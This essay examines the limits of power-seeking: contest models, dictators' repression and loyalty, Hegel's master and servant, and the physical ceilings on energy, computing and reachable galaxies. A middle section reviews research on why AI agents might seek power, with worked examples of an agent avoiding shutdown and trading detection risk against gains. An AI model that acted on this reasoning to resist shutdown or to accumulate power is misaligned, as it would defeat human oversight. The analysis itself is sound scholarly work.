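The economist Gordon Tullock modeled rivals who think before they act. They compete for a prize worth *V*, such as control of a government, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Neither the winner nor the losers get back what they spend.

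Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. If each spends 1, each has an even chance and an average gain of 49. If one raises its spending to 9, its chance rises to 90% and its average gain to 81. The other then does best by spending 21, and the first does best by responding with nearly 25. When both spend 25, neither can gain by changing. Each still has an even chance of winning, but its average gain has fallen from 49 to 25.

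In general, *n* equal rivals together spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. Two rivals spend *V*/4 each, or half the prize between them. Ten rivals spend 0.9*V* in total, so if the prize is 100, each spends 9 for a one-in-ten chance of winning and expects a net gain of 1. If the contest is repeated every year, they keep spending this much each year indefinitely, even though the prize never grows. A ceiling on the total amount of power therefore does not end the pursuit, because each rival can still gain or lose a share of it.

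Rivals may spend power itself, as when armies destroy each other. In that case two rivals use up half of the power they are fighting over. If each just wants as much power as possible, they would do better to divide it peacefully and keep 50 each. They may fail to do so because neither trusts the other to keep the agreement, which is the problem Hobbes wanted a sovereign to solve. The problem is harder if both care only about rank, because an equal division gives neither what it wants and no sovereign could put both first.

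### Dictators and the people they rule

A ruler can also run into limits at home. In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990), the economist Ronald Wintrobe compared two extreme kinds of dictator. A "tin-pot" wants palaces, Mercedes-Benzes and Swiss bank accounts, and spends as little as he can to stay in office and enjoy them. A totalitarian wants as much power over the population as possible. Wintrobe later treated these as the two ends of a scale. In his general model, as described in *The Independent Review* (1999), a dictator maximises a weighted average of power and personal consumption.

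Dictators of both kinds get their power from repression and from loyalty, which they buy with jobs, subsidies and favours. Up to a point, repression increases loyalty, because supporting anyone else becomes dangerous. Beyond that point it reduces loyalty, perhaps because even faithful supporters begin to fear arrest. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, a dictator's power is his people's loyalty plus twice his level of repression.

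| Repression | Loyalty | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 27 |
| 2 | 28 | 32 |
| 3 | 29 | 35 |
| 4 | 28 | 36 |
| 5 | 25 | 35 |
| 6 | 20 | 32 |

A tin-pot dictator who needs a power of 32 to stay in office chooses a repression level of 2. A totalitarian dictator raises repression to 4. Loyalty has started to fall by then, but the extra repression still adds more to his power than the lost loyalty takes away. At 5, he would lose more power than he gained. His power therefore has a limit even if no rival is strong enough to challenge him, because he depends on people who can withdraw their support.

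The two also react differently to good times. If a boom raised loyalty by 5 points at every level of repression, the tin-pot could stay in office with a repression level of only 1. Wintrobe (2001), in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, concludes that tin-pots repress less when the economy improves, whereas totalitarians repress more. In the table, the totalitarian would repress more if prosperity also made people put up with more repression before their loyalty fell. According to *Purge to succeed*, a Times Higher Education review of Wintrobe's book, Wintrobe thought the shah of Iran made a typical tin-pot mistake by relaxing repression when the economy got worse, which was when he needed more of it to stay in office.

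Money limits a dictator too. Capéau describes one whose income comes from a single export crop. The dictator buys it from farmers at a price he sets and sells it abroad. If the world price is 10 and he pays farmers 7, he has 3 left for his police. Paying them 4 would double his police budget, but he would lose the farmers' loyalty. A rise in the world price would let him spend more on both the police and the farmers, but he would still have to choose how to divide the money between them.

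A totalitarian who reached the best level in the table might not know it. People who fear a ruler have reason to praise him whatever they think, so the more he represses them, the less he can trust the loyalty he sees. Economists call this the dictator's dilemma. He can hire more guards and informers, but then he has to worry about the guards. Like Hobbes's farmer, he may keep seeking power because he cannot be sure of what he has, though he started out wanting power for itself.

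### A ruler with no rivals left

Suppose a ruler has defeated everyone and nobody could ever threaten her again. If she wanted power only for security, she can stop pursuing it. In Richardson's model, once the other country's arms fall to zero, her own target for arms falls to 10, however large her army was during the race, or to zero if her only grievance was against that country. In Tullock's model, a contestant without rivals wins the prize with hardly any effort.

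The condition that nobody could *ever* threaten a ruler is very hard to meet. Mearsheimer's regional power has no equal nearby and still watches for one to appear on another continent. An heir might become impatient, or a general might change sides. A ruler who wanted security might therefore keep guarding her position for the rest of her life, but she would be glad to stop if she could.

A ruler who wanted to be superior is in a stranger position, described by the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Hegel imagines two people who each want the other to recognise them as free and independent. They fight, and each risks his life to prove that he values something above staying alive. If one kills the other, the survivor has nobody to recognise him. If one gives in, he becomes a servant and the winner becomes his master. The master has all the obedience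 he could want, but the only person who recognises him is someone whose opinion he no longer respects. The servant may even end up better off, because he has to work and can see his own skill in the things he makes, while the master only consumes them.

Hobbes made a similar observation about praise, writing that people try to please those whose judgement they value but despise praise from those they despise.

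Hegel's argument applies to rulers who want recognition. It does not apply to a ruler who only wants more power than anybody else, since she does not care what others think of her. She can have this even if everyone else is her servant, and loses it only if she is left completely alone. Unlike the ruler who wanted security, she therefore has a reason to keep other people alive, though also a reason to keep them weak. O'Brien's Party has a similar aim, since it intends always to have heretics to crush.

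She might still feel that first place means little when nobody could have taken it from her. She could then try competing with the dead. Plutarch reports that Julius Caesar wept in Spain because Alexander, at the same age, had already been king of so many peoples. This is an exception to Hobbes's claim that people contend only with the living. But dead rivals cannot grow stronger, so a ruler's rivalry with Alexander would end permanently once she overtook him.

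### Power that others can share

All of this assumes that one person's power threatens or reduces another's, which is often not the case. The deferential friends in Tarsney's example all have absolute power over their pizza, but only while they all stay deferential. If one of them came to hate mushrooms and refused to defer, the rest would lose that power without having done anything. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent has to disempower others to gain power.

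Other abilities are easier to share. A woman who learns to read does not make her neighbour less able to read, and a new vaccine can give everyone more control over their lives at once. In Richardson's terms, *k* is then zero, and each person acquires as much ability as she wants for her own reasons. Morgenthau, too, hoped for something better than the struggle he described. Rösch shows that Morgenthau, in his early European writings, distinguished *pouvoir*, the power to dominate others, from *puissance*, the power of people who act together for a common good. Like power as Arendt understands it, *puissance* exists only as long as people cooperate.

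That may not satisfy someone who wants power for its own sake and also wants to be sure of keeping it. Each of the pizza eaters depends on the others' goodwill, which can run out. A Hobbesian in the group might therefore ask for a formal right to choose the toppings, which only one of them could have. But this would be risky, because friends who had always let her have her way might start to resist once she demanded it.

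## Why AI agents with other goals would want power, and how much

Hobbes's farmer wants power because his neighbours might take his crops. An AI agent could have a similar reason to want power, whatever it cared about instead. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that highly intelligent machines would want to survive, keep their goals from changing, improve themselves and gather resources. Bostrom made much the same case in 2012.

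Survival is the easiest example of something an agent would want for the sake of another goal, since a robot can't fetch the coffee if it no longer works. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* repeats Bostrom's example of an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and it would have a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off. Tarsney notes that neither Omohundro nor Bostrom said much about power as such. Later writers grouped survival, learning and acquiring resources under power, since they all let an agent do more.

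Some goals are better served without seeking power first. Gallow points out that an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. Instrumental convergence is therefore a claim about most goals, and testing it requires a way to count goals and a way to measure power.

### An average over many goals

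Alex Turner studied why agents would want power as a means before arguing that training could make them want it for its own sake. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A goal is a way of assigning rewards to the states. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 1/2, a reward counts half as much for each step it is delayed.

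To find the power of a state *s*, take a goal at random and work out the most reward an agent could collect from *s* if it acted perfectly. Then do the same for all the other goals and take the average:

power of *s* = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the highest total reward attainable from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

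Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A permanently switched-off agent can only stay in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single reward. If an agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3. With *n* states to choose from, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.9 for nine states and 0.99 for ninety-nine. The second option adds 0.17 to its power, and the hundredth adds about 0.0001.

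This measure has a ceiling. An agent can't do better than getting the highest reward of any state at every step, so its power can't exceed the average of that highest reward over all the goals. It reaches this limit if it can move from its present state to any other in one step and stay in whichever state it chooses. If no goal gives a reward above 1, power can't exceed 1, but the ceiling would rise if goals could give larger rewards.

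Empowerment counts how many different results an agent can bring about. This measure instead averages how well the results would serve various goals, so it depends on which goals are included. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal were to be switched off, the switched-off state would have the most power.

### Swapping the rewards

Their main theorems avoid this problem by counting rearrangements of a goal. For example, an agent might face a lever and a door. The lever switches the agent off permanently. The door leads to a hall, from which the agent can go to a library or a laboratory and stay there. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward.

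Any three different rewards, such as 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the switched-off state, the library and the laboratory in six ways. In two of them, the switched-off state gets the highest reward, so the agent should pull the lever. In the other four, it should go through the door. If the hall led to a thousand rooms and every place had a different reward, the door would be best for 1,000 out of every 1,001 arrangements.

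The general proof pairs goals off in a similar way. If a goal makes the lever best, swapping the reward for being switched off with the reward for the library makes the door best. Every goal that favours the lever therefore has a partner that favours the door, and some goals that favour the door are left over. The proof requires the options behind one choice to include a copy of the options behind the other. Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the only outcome is the "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Most goals therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

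The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) assume a finite world in which the agent always knows what state it is in and acts perfectly. According to a note to the published version, perfect behaviour can differ greatly from what real systems learn. The "most" in the theorems also gives every rearrangement of a goal the same weight, however unlikely anyone is to build an agent with that goal. The paper only conjectures that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

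The agent in the example keeps its options open only until it has walked through the hall to whichever room it likes best. It then stays there and gives up the other room. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would stay in the hall, as the agent that sought empowerment stayed in the centre of its grid.

### What a larger set of lotteries is worth

Tarsney makes fewer assumptions about goals. He imagines an agent with random preferences over outcomes, where every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite and any pattern of preferences is possible. He assumes only that the agent prefers some outcomes to others and that it maximises expected utility. He then asks which positions such an agent would choose, treating power as the set of lotteries an agent can bring about.

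In the empty plot example, suppose the agent can have either the owner's position, which lets it secure the park or the school, or a lesser one, which lets it secure only the park. If it prefers the park, the extra option neither helps nor hurts, so it picks a position at random. If it prefers the school, it chooses the owner's position. The two preferences are equally likely, so three in four agents would choose the owner's position, leaving aside those that like both equally.

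Tarsney's Proposition 1 generalises this. If one set of lotteries contains everything in another and something more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set. No agent can do better with the smaller set, since the larger one includes everything in it. Some agents do worse with the smaller set, because it lacks at least one lottery that the larger set contains. A straight line (or a plane, if there are more outcomes) can always separate this lottery from the whole smaller set. Some utility function therefore gives this lottery a higher value than any in the smaller set, and an agent with that function, or one close to it, strictly prefers the larger set.

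Proposition 2 is stronger but applies to fewer cases. The resident's single point lies inside the councillor's triangle without touching its edges. Whenever one set surrounds another in this way, a random agent is certain to choose the larger. The agent can improve on its favourite lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Because the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, it still contains the new lottery.

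Gallow had objected that claims like these can be true but trivial. If "power" means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, then power is useful in the same trivial way as free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results also concern what agents would give up for power. When one set surrounds another, any agent with preferences would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to move from the smaller set to the larger one.

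How much risk an agent should take to gain power depends on its goal. Suppose a resident could try to become a councillor, but the attempt might make it certain that the flats are built. A resident who wants only a park has a 1/3 chance of getting one now and would have a 3/4 chance as a councillor, so he should accept any risk below about 56%. A resident who would be equally happy with a park or a school has a 2/3 chance of getting one of them now and would have a 7/8 chance as a councillor, so he should accept a risk of no more than about 24%.

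Tarsney uses the same idea to explain why agents would want to survive and to learn. A living agent could do nothing and leave the world roughly as it would be without the agent, so being alive gives it every lottery that death would and usually more. Similarly, an agent can always ignore free information, so learning it takes away no options. He admits that real choices are rarely this simple, because almost every option rules out something that another would have allowed, as when a councillor who runs for mayor gives up her quiet evenings.

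### A veto or a push

It would be convenient if a single scale of power could predict what agents choose in every case. Tarsney's Proposition 5 rules this out, at least for anyone who knows nothing more about the agent's preferences. In his example, an agent must choose between two kinds of influence. With three outcomes, they come to this:

| | What the agent can do | If only one outcome is bad | If only one outcome is good |
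|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | rule out one outcome, leaving the others with 1/2 each | 1 | 0.5 |
| Push | raise one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The last two columns show the expected utility for agents that assign 1 to a good outcome and 0 to a bad one. An agent that is easy to please wants the veto, because it only needs to avoid the one thing it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please wants the push. A random agent will almost certainly choose the veto if it is very likely to be easy to please, and the push if it is very likely to be hard to please, so no ranking that puts one above the other can be right in both cases.

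Here too, the two ways of measuring power over the plot give different rankings. The veto scores higher on the average over all events (0.75 against 0.7), while the push scores higher on the outcome that the agent is least able to promote (0.6 against 0.5). An agent that wants a park does not have to choose between the measures, since its goal determines which kind of influence is more useful.

These disagreements disappear when it comes to absolute power. It includes every lottery, so no agent, whether easy or hard to please, can do better with anything else. Near-absolute power is almost as good. An agent that can give any outcome a probability of 0.99 has an expected utility of at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever it wants. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts most about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute power or something close to it. It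 may predict little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and trying to gain power is risky.

By the same arithmetic, going from a 0.99 probability of success to certainty can add at most 0.01 to the agent's expected utility. If taking that last step would lower its expected utility by more than that in other ways, the agent should not take it.

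### Six units of power

An agent that wants power as a means has enough when the loss from getting more would exceed the gain. Suppose an agent has one goal, such as proving a theorem, and success is worth 1. Without power it is certain to fail. Each unit of power halves its chance of failure, but getting each unit involves a loss of 0.01.

The first unit raises the agent's chance of success from zero to 50%, the second to 75% and the third to 87.5%. The sixth raises it from 96.9% to 98.4%, a gain worth 0.0156, so the agent acquires that unit. The seventh would add only 0.0078, so the agent stops at six.

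| Cost of each unit | Units bought | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 0.01 | 6 | 1.6% |
| 0.001 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 0.0001 | 13 | 0.01% |
| nothing | no limit | keeps falling |

In every row, the agent wants to prove only one theorem. If it gives up nothing to gain power, it never has a reason to stop, because another unit always makes success a little more likely. A limited goal is therefore not enough to limit how much power an agent wants.

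The amount of power an agent would buy grows much more slowly than the value it places on its goal. If success were worth 100 instead of 1 and each unit still cost 0.01, the agent would buy thirteen units, about twice as many, because each unit is only half as useful as the one before.

Risk can stop an agent from seeking more power even when gaining it takes no resources. Suppose each attempt to gain a unit carries a 1% risk that someone notices and switches the agent off, in which case it fails. With five units, the agent has a 96.9% chance of success if it stops there and a 97.5% chance if it tries for a sixth, allowing for the risk, so it tries. With six units, its chance is 98.4% if it stops and 98.2% if it tries for a seventh, so it again stops at six. If the risk were 5%, it would stop at four.

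### Useful to have, costly to get

Gallow thinks that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that having power would be useful to an agent with the claim that the agent would be likely to pursue it. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, for example, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take and he might well fail.

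Some people have told him that gaining power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligent agent. He answers that a downside is something the agent does not want, so they are assuming they know what it wants. His answer seems only half right. Whether an agent minds deceiving people depends on its desires, but a more capable agent is less likely to fail at what it attempts, whatever it desires, so some of the downsides should be smaller.

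To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. He finds that for any two single actions, Sia is just as likely to prefer one as the other, however different their consequences. This does not contradict Tarsney, who compares positions from which an agent will make further choices. But unlike Tarsney, Gallow lets Sia care about how things come about, so a park she got by taking over the council is a different outcome from a park she got by waiting. Taking over the council then no longer gives her everything that waiting would have, and Tarsney's first two propositions do not apply.

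Gallow has a point, since an agent that loved calculating pi might dislike spending time on conquest. But if Sia cared a great deal about the park and only slightly about how she got it, Tarsney's results would still be a good guide to what she would do.

Gallow does find that random desires would bias Sia towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards options that lead to further choices. To illustrate the last bias, he imagines that Sia can take a prize today and end the game, or wait and see a different prize tomorrow. If there are five prizes and she is equally likely to prefer any of them, she has only a 1/5 chance of taking the first.

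Gallow denies that this amounts to a desire for power. Suppose Sia can end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and she gets the same choice each time she survives. Playing leads to more choices, so if her desires are random, she is likely to play. Similarly, killing everyone might remove a threat to her, but it would leave her with fewer decisions to make, since other people force many decisions on us. One commenter objected that most random desires would favour gaining control early and using it later. Gallow replied in *Instrumental Convergence?* that plans for gaining power are also less predictable, which counts against them. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

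He also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". A person asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Tarsney replies that the probability need not be high to be worrying. An even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough. But Gallow's results don't establish a probability that high. With three possible actions, Sia is at least 25% likely to choose any one of them, but with eleven the minimum drops to 0.1%, and a real agent has far more than eleven.

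### A salary and a bank robbery

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also asks how much power an agent would pursue. He hopes to be paid every month, because money helps him do many of the things he wants. He would not rob a bank, even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Like most people, he does not want to rule the world. To conclude that AI agents would be a catastrophe, one would have to show that they are likely to pursue so much power that humanity would be permanently disempowered.

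Thorstad's distinction is about where an agent stops. In the example above, suppose the agent can buy its first three units honestly for 0.01 each, but has to harm someone to get each further unit. If it counts each harm as a loss of 0.2, it stops at three, because the fourth unit would gain only 0.0625. An agent that ignored the harm would buy six. But an agent that cares about people may still harm them if it values success enough. If success were worth 100, the agent that counts each harm as a loss of 0.2 would buy eight units and harm people for five of them. Thorstad calls this kind of failure "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal enough to outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity.

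Thorstad doubts that anyone will build agents with goals so badly wrong. He accepts that designers will make mistakes, but thinks an agent that valued green tea slightly too much would not endanger anyone. He discusses Stuart Russell's story about a machine that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. When Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a language model can understand what people mean, which the machine in the story apparently did not. It is weaker evidence about how an agent would behave, because a system can describe the right thing to do in a conversation and do something else when carrying out a task.

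Thorstad also has three objections to Turner's argument. One is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking over. An agent might resist being switched off only because it wanted to keep saving whales, and Turner's measure would count this as seeking power. Turner and colleagues are partly open to this objection, since they say they don't yet know when agents that seek power in their sense would disempower others.

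Another objection imagines a place called Dreamland, which agents can enter but never leave. Inside, they can move freely among a huge number of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the outside world offers, so by Turner's reasoning going in would serve most goals better than staying out. People could then make AI agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. If that sounds absurd, it is presumably because an agent would regard all the sheep as much the same. But then the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it wants, just as a dial with a thousand useless settings gives nobody much power.

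This seems a good objection to counting states, but the older argument about coffee does not depend on counting them. An agent that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid both Dreamland and being switched off, because it could not fetch coffee in either case.

Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's goals tells us little about the agent. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Swapping the values of these outcomes would make him a robber, but he was never equally likely to become one, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn right from wrong made his actual values much more likely. He thinks a superintelligent agent with reasonable training would be in a similar position. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but say it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney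 likewise says he has given no reason to think real agents will have random goals. So the theorems describe what to expect of an agent if we know nothing about its goals, and what we know about real agents may make the danger larger or smaller.

### What the agent does at the ceiling

Suppose an agent has ten years to make as many paperclips as it can, and starts with one machine that can spend each year either making 1,000 paperclips or building a copy of itself. If the machine only makes paperclips, it makes 10,000. If it and all its copies spend the first eight years making more copies, there are 256 machines, which make 512,000 paperclips in the last two years. Copying for nine years does equally well, and no plan does better. For the first eight years, the agent would seem to an observer to care only about growing.

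Now suppose there is only enough steel for 64 machines. The agent has built them all after six years and uses them to make paperclips for the other four. It makes 256,000 paperclips in all, half as many as it would without the limit.

A limit on the number of machines can help the agent start making paperclips. With no deadline and no limit on copying, it might put off the first paperclip forever, but if there is room for only 64 machines, it has no reason to wait after the sixth year.

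An agent that wants power as a means therefore still has a use for it after reaching the limit. If an agent with absolute power over the empty plot wants a park, it can have one built, and what it does with its power afterwards depends on its goal. If it wanted children to have somewhere to play this summer, it could hand the plot back in September. If it wanted the park to stay there for good, it would have the same worry as Hobbes's farmer and might keep its power for as long as anyone else could build on the land. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would never hand the plot back, whether or not the park had been built.

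## How far away the ceiling is

An agent can have all possible power over one empty plot of land without being very powerful. Most people who crave power want far more than that, and none has come close to the most that physics allows, because other limits stop them first.

### Limits that people meet first

The most obvious limit is death. A ruler who comes to power at thirty and dies at eighty has fifty years to increase her power. If it grows by 2% a year, she ends with 2.7 times what she started with, and if it grows by 10% a year, 117 times.

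Her attention is also limited. Giving one minute to each of 100 million subjects would take her 285 years at sixteen hours a day. So she leaves nearly everything to people who act in her name, and they don't always do what she wants. Suppose each official directs ten others, so that eight levels of officials reach 100 million people. If each level passes on an order correctly 95% of the time, the order arrives intact 66% of the time. A ninth level would let her reach ten times as many people but lower that figure to 63%.

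A ruler may therefore have as much power by middle age as she ever will. But unlike an agent with absolute power, she can still want more, because there is plenty more that she can't get.

Some agents might escape these limits. O'Brien's Party expects to outlive its members. An AI agent that could copy itself might have its attention limited only by the number of computers it had, and could give its orders to copies that shared its goals. The physical limits matter more for agents like these.

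### Why Alexander wept

In Plutarch's *De Tranquillitate Animi* (an essay on contentment, in a 1939 translation), Alexander the Great wept when he heard the philosopher Anaxarchus talk about an infinite number of worlds. When his friends asked why, he answered that with so many worlds, "we have not yet become lords of a single one". The popular story is almost the opposite. In it, Alexander saw how much he ruled and wept because there were no more worlds to conquer. Quotewise, a website of quotations, includes the popular version with a note that it is technically a misquote.

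Alexander has reached the ceiling in the popular story, but in Plutarch's version he has just learned that there isn't one. This doesn't comfort him, perhaps because he is thinking about his share of the worlds. Each world he conquered would add to his total, but if there are infinitely many, a thousand are no larger a share than one.

Plutarch contrasts Alexander with the philosopher Crates, who owned a bag and a threadbare cloak and spent his life laughing as if he were at a festival. Plutarch thinks contentment depends on a person's disposition. If he is right, a higher or lower ceiling would not have helped Alexander. But the height of the ceiling still affects what an ambitious agent can do. Physicists now describe a universe with more worlds than anyone could conquer in a billion years, but probably only a finite number that anyone could reach.

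### What 2% a year adds up to

A quantity growing 2% a year doubles every 35 years and grows by a factor of 10⁷⁰ in about 8,100 years. Karnofsky points out in *This Can't Go On* that our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. If the world economy kept growing at this rate for 8,200 years, each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's, which he does not think will happen.

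Energy runs out sooner. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, and compares this with the light available on larger scales. The last column below shows how long energy use could grow by 2% a year before it needed all of that light.

| Source of light | Watts | Years of 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 2×10¹⁷ | 490 |
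| The Sun | 4×10²⁶ | 1,570 |
| The Milky Way | 4×10³⁷ | 2,850 |
| All the galaxies that anyone could still reach | 4×10⁴⁶ | 3,900 |

These estimates may be badly wrong. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, and that dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7% of its mass as energy. Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, writes that people have often passed limits that earlier forecasters thought were final. He is more confident about limits that follow from well-tested physics, but says the true limits could also be lower than the estimates. Even a large error, though, would make little difference to how long steady growth could last. If a million times as much energy were available, growth of 2% a year would use it up only about 700 years later.

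In practice, growth at this rate would stop before the last two rows of the table, because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across and nobody could reach most of it in 2,850 years. Suppose an agent expands in every direction at the speed of light and already uses everything within its reach. The volume it controls grows with the cube of *t*, the number of years since it set out, so its growth rate is 3*t*²/*t*³, or 3/*t* a year. That is 2% after 150 years, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.0003% after a million. An agent that had left some resources unused could grow faster for a while by using them, but would then have to slow down too.

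An agent that only wants to gain something every year would do much better. In year 1,000,000 it would add a million times as much volume as in year 1,000, although this would be a far smaller percentage of what it already had.

Some of Karnofsky's readers objected that growth need not use more material, since people could keep finding better things to do with what they have. *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* is his reply to them. The same question arises for power, and the answer depends partly on how power is measured. Suppose an agent could put each of 10⁷⁰ atoms into either of two states. Measured in bits, as empowerment is, its power would be 10⁷⁰ bits, and an agent that started with one bit and grew by 2% a year would get there in about 8,100 years. But if the agent counted the possible arrangements of the atoms, growing by 2% a year would mean adding only one bit every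 35 years, and the growth could continue for more than 10⁷¹ years. An agent that wanted steady growth could therefore have it for an extremely long time by choosing the second measure, although an observer would hardly notice that it was growing.

### Galaxies that nobody can reach

Because the expansion of space is speeding up, light that leaves the Earth today will never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. He estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those that astronomers can observe. A civilisation with ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter.

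The ceiling is also falling, but slowly. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, or one part in 5 billion of the total. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20%. Ord concludes that a civilisation should accept even a very long delay if it noticeably improved the chance of success. An agent that wanted the highest possible peak of power should be equally patient, unless a rival might set out first.

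Reaching a galaxy does not guarantee control over it. Envoys who travel more than half of the 16.5 billion light years can never return or send back a report. A ruler could therefore act in 20 billion galaxies but learn the results in only about 2 billion. This is the problem of the nine levels of officials on a far larger scale. She would have to choose envoys who would still want what she wanted billions of years later.

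Within about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut off each group of galaxies from all the others. An agent who had ruled the whole affectable universe would then have power over only her own group, however well she had defended her position. Our group has 55 galaxies, so the ceiling for a single agent here would have fallen by a factor of several hundred million.

Like the agent that closes half of the remaining gap every year, she would never quite have reached the ceiling. A traveller at the speed of light could visit half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion, but a few would always remain ahead.

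### Limits on thinking

An agent also needs to work out how to use its resources, and physics limits how much computing it can do. Vinding quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the best possible one-kilogram, one-litre computer could perform 10⁵¹ operations a second on 10³¹ bits. Computers at the time of Lloyd's calculation managed about 10¹⁰ operations a second on 10¹⁰ bits. If their performance kept doubling every two years, they would reach his limit in about 250 years.

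Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, argue that even a civilisation that gathered energy from across the universe could process only a finite amount of information. They imagine machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Only radiation from within half the distance to the horizon arrives, and that region is an eighth of the total volume. This radiation loses energy on the way because space is expanding, and on average only an eighth of the energy survives. The civilisation therefore receives at most 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5×10⁶⁷ joules.

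If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, faint radiation from the horizon sets a lowest possible temperature. Processing one bit at that temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, and dividing the total energy by this minimum gives the most bits that could ever be processed, about 1.35×10¹²⁰. Krauss and Starkman conclude that no civilisation could keep doubling its computing power at the usual pace for more than 600 years.

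### Whether power could last for ever

A limit on how much power an agent can have at one time need not limit how long the agent can keep it. In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) argued that life could continue for ever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that a living thing could take any physical form and run at any temperature. A colder creature would think more slowly, but each thought would take less energy. If each thought took half as much energy as the one before, infinitely many thoughts would need, in total, only twice as much energy as the first.

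Dyson saw that it would be difficult to get rid of heat. If a creature halves its temperature, it produces a quarter as much heat but can radiate away only an eighth as much, so it eventually overheats. His solution was hibernation. The creature would be awake for a smaller and smaller fraction of the time and keep radiating heat while it slept. In his example, its total experience grows with the fourth root of time, so it doubles only when the universe is sixteen times as old. A society as complex as present-day humanity could live like this forever on the energy the Sun gives off in eight hours.

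Krauss and Starkman answered Dyson in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* (1999) reports their conclusion that no civilisation could steadily slow its thinking in the way he proposed. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* mentions two specific worries. A creature must erase old memories to make room for new ones, which takes energy, and the alarm clock that ends each hibernation might break.

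Dyson's argument also needs a universe that keeps getting colder. If the expansion keeps accelerating, the temperature will stop falling at about 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Ord expects this to happen in about 1.4 trillion years. From then on, each thought that erases information needs at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of such thoughts. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) accepts that the original scheme fails in such a universe, but reports that Dyson later defended its central idea by replacing digital computers with analog ones.

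All this depends on dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration. When Ord wrote, measurements suggested that its density was constant but did not rule out other possibilities. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach, and Dyson's scheme might work. Ord suspects that the civilisation's share would still be finite, because in a large enough universe it would eventually meet others with similar aims. If dark energy instead grew stronger, it could tear everything apart at a definite date, and nobody would have any power after that.

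Even if Dyson was right, his kind of immortality would not suit every agent that wanted to hold power. Any steady use of energy eventually exhausts a finite supply, so the creature has to do less and less. An agent that wanted never to lose all its power might be satisfied with this, but one that wanted to stay above a set level would not.

### Whether a distant ceiling matters

No living person will run out of galaxies to control, so one could conclude that the puzzle about power at its limit has no practical importance.

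The ceiling matters little to an agent that wants to hold power. Suppose an agent had the 3.5×10⁶⁷ joules that Krauss and Starkman calculated and could store them indefinitely. At humanity's present rate of use, they would last about 10⁴⁷ years. Such an agent might never reach the ceiling, and has much more reason to worry about rivals and accidents.

For an agent that wants steady growth, the same store would last only about 5,300 years if it started at humanity's present rate of energy use and used 2% more each year. It would fall short sooner than that, because it could not collect the energy fast enough. If it relied on starlight, its growth would drop below 2% within 2,850 years. By then, even light could have covered less than one part in 10²⁰ of the volume it can eventually reach, so nearly all the power in the universe would still be available.

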